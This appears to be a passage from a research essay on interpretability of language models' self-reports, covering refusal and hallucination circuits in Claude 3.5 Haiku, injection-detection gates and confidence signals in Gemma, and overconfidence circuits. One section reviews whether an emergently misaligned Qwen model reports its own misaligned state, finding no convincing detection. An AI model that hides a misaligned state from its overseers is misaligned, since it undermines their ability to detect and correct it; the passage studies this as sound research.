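Claude 3.5 Haiku has a circuit that looks much more like Gemma's gates. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin (an obscure or invented name) plays, the model apologizes that it can't find a sports figure by that name. Researchers who traced this reply with a type of transcoder found a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so the refusal is on by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it.

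When the question names Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". The researchers then activated the known-answer features for Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed these features for Jordan, the model expressed uncertainty in some replies.

The circuit also explains some confident errors. Suppose K is the activity of the known-name features. In this example, with invented numbers, the push towards refusing is 10 − 2K (but never below 0), and the push towards naming something is always 6.

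| Question | K | Push towards refusing | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport played by Michael Batkin | 0 | 10 | refusal |
| Sport played by Michael Jordan | 5 | 0 | correct answer |
| Paper by Andrej Karpathy | 3 | 4 | wrong answer |

When asked for a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-name features, and when the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model refused to answer.

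The known-name features activate when a name is familiar, even when the model can't recall the particular fact needed to answer the question. Once they weaken the refusal, the rest of the network produces the most plausible title it can. The reply sounds confident because suppressing the refusal removes the part of the answer that would have expressed doubt.

The comparison with Gemma's gate features is close:

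| | Gemma 3 27B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Default reply | "no" | "I can't answer" |
| What suppresses it | many weak signals from an injection | features for known names and answers |
| Too little suppression | missed injection | needless refusal |
| Suppression without good reason | false report | confident error |

The evidence for Gemma's circuit is stronger in one respect, because Macar and colleagues set the gates to values that had occurred in a real clean or injected run. In Haiku, the interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Haiku's circuit probably has parts that haven't been found.

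Both defaults seem to depend on training as an assistant. Without the conversation format, Haiku answers the question about Batkin by guessing pickleball. Models may learn to recognize names before they learn to refuse. In separate work, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a base model and found directions for known and unknown names. The same directions controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training seems to have linked an existing signal to refusal.

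### Recognizing a subject and responding to it

A model can detect something internally without that having a fixed effect on its reply. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied politically sensitive questions in nine open models from five developers. All nine models' activations distinguished these questions from neutral ones, but the replies ranged from factual answers to refusals and slanted accounts. Frank attributes the differences to how post-training taught each model to respond once it had recognized the subject.

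With only 48 questions and thousands of dimensions, a probe separated the two groups perfectly, but this is weak evidence because it did equally well on its training data when Frank shuffled the labels. Testing the probe on subjects left out of its training was more informative. At the best layer, it was right about 94% to 100% of the time in the eight models tested. A probe trained to tell injected runs from clean ones needs the same check.

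Frank also changed the replies by subtracting the direction for sensitive subjects from the activations:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v,

where v has length 1. Three of the four models tested then gave mostly accurate answers. But this intervention changes the signal that later layers would use to recognize the subject, so it can't separate recognition from response. It can also do much more than remove the direction. Setting α to 1 would remove it completely. In one model, most refusals persisted at α = 2 and were gone at α = 8, which reverses the component and makes it seven times as large.

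The comparison between models is therefore the better evidence that recognition doesn't determine the response. Frank presents the sequence of recognition, routing and output as a description rather than a circuit. The results don't show whether the routing works by suppressing a default.

### A misaligned state that goes unreported

Narrow fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations as well, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would report such a state. They used two methods:

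- They compared the activations of the original model and a misaligned version on harmful requests, then injected the main direction of difference as a vector.
- They let the misaligned version process the first turn of the conversation and passed its cached keys and values to the original model, which answered the question.

The second method is closer to a natural state, because a model produced all of the cached activations without any added vector.

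Neither method gave convincing evidence of detection. On average, the vector raised P(yes) by 2.0 percentage points on questions about the model's internal state and by 16.6 points on ambiguous control questions, such as whether a calzone is a pizza. The model swap raised it by 0.8 and 11.9 points.

These figures don't prove that the control questions moved more in logits than the detection questions, because the ambiguous control questions start near 50%. Going from 50% to 66.6% takes about 0.7 logits, and the same shift would raise a detection question from 0.8% to only 1.6%. An equal shift on every question could therefore produce much of the gap. Such a shift would not be detection, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues are right not to claim any.

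The one exception was the poetic prompt with no background document, where the vector raised "yes" by 32.9 points on the internal-state question and by only 0.7 on the controls. This is one prompt out of 24, and it asks whether anything is "echoing", to which a model could answer "yes" without detecting that something is wrong. The test would be worth repeating with new vectors.

The null result for the swap is also limited, because the fixed first turn, with its reply of two braces, may have given the misaligned version little chance to differ from the original. A first turn with a harmful request would be a fairer test.

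### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

The most detailed work on natural signals concerns confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examines Gemma 3 27B, the same model in which Macar and colleagues found the gates. The model answers a trivia question and then rates its confidence in words. It might compute the rating only when asked for it, or it might evaluate the answer beforehand and store the result.

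The evidence favors the view that the model stores a confidence signal after answering and uses it later to produce the rating. Adding steering vectors for high or low confidence at the line break right after the answer changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the colon just before the rating, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break did not change the rating.

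The researchers then corrupted the answer's tokens, which reduced the stated confidence to its lowest level. Restoring the original activation at the line break partly restored the confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. They also transferred line-break activations from one question to another. An activation from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, while swaps between two high-confidence answers did not. The line break therefore carries information about confidence and not only about the content of the answer.

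Blocking attention showed that information passes from the answer to the line break, and then to the colon. The first word of the rating changed in about 20% of trials when the line break couldn't attend to the answer, and in about 21% when the colon couldn't attend to the line break. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. These results come from a short prompt. With a longer one, blocking the colon's attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passes through the tokens in between.

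By about layer 35 in Gemma, then, a natural signal has reached the position where the report forms. Macar and colleagues inject at layer 37 in their main experiments, and the gates start at layer 45. The two reports can't depend on the same early steps, but they could still share late MLPs. Restoring or suppressing the gates while Gemma rates its confidence would show whether they do.

The stored signal seems to contribute to more than one kind of report. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues found in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) that activations at the same line break predict whether a model will notice an error, even after accounting for its stated confidence. These activations also predict which errors the model can correct. When the researchers corrupted the answer, they could restore error detection by intervening on these activations.

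A model can report an internal signal accurately and still be wrong about whether its answer is correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds a confidence signal in Gemma even before it begins to answer a multiple-choice question. The signal predicts the confidence Gemma states, but it separates right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

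### Components that push confidence up

Models often state too much confidence in their answers. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. When a model answered wrongly, they asked it to rate its confidence, then replaced the answer with the correct one and asked again. They studied the cases where the model was less confident in the correct answer.

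The researchers measured the average logit of high ratings minus that of low ratings. They used integrated gradients to rank the connections between components and selected the top 3,000, less than 0.6% of the total. Removing these connections reduced the measure by 74% to 79%. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, including the layer 30 MLP in Qwen and one attention head in layer 14 of Llama.

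A model that got the question wrong probably finds the correct answer less likely than its own, which may explain why the correct answer lowers confidence. Replacing the model's answer is also a kind of prefill. The circuit may track whether the answer is one the model would have given, much as Haiku's known-name features track familiarity. Zhao and colleagues' selection of cases makes this more likely, because it excludes those where the correct answer raised confidence.

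Replacing ten components' outputs with averages made Llama's ratings look almost perfectly calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.570 to 0.018, and the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), fell from 0.495 to 0.161. However, a model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence has no gap and a Brier score of

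0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16.

The intervention may therefore have lowered every rating without helping Llama tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised the same doubt about detection.

### One circuit or a recurring shape?

Almost any yes-or-no decision can be described as a default answer that evidence suppresses. If a model outputs "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds 5, we could say that it defaults to "no" and that stronger evidence suppresses this default. The description is informative only if the evidence weakens components that push for the default, instead of adding support for the other answer.

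Gemma's gates meet this condition, since the features that promote "yes" hardly matter. Haiku's "can't answer" features probably meet it too. The confidence circuits fit it less well, since Zhao and colleagues found components that actively push the rating up, and steering in Gemma moves the rating both up and down. Nobody knows which components produce the answer in Lindsey's prefill experiment.

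The two clear cases are both negative replies that seem to depend on training as an assistant. Such training often penalizes unfounded claims, so it could produce the same arrangement in several separate circuits. This seems more likely than a single circuit for all self-reports, because Opus 4.1 uses different layers for injected thoughts and prefilled words. But Gemma's strongest gate responds to ordinary uses of "no", so it could also help produce refusals about unfamiliar names.

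Researchers could check this by asking Gemma 3 27B about familiar and unfamiliar people and recording the gates. If familiar names suppressed the gates, they could then copy the suppressed values into a run with an unfamiliar name. A confident wrong answer would mean that the two defaults share components.
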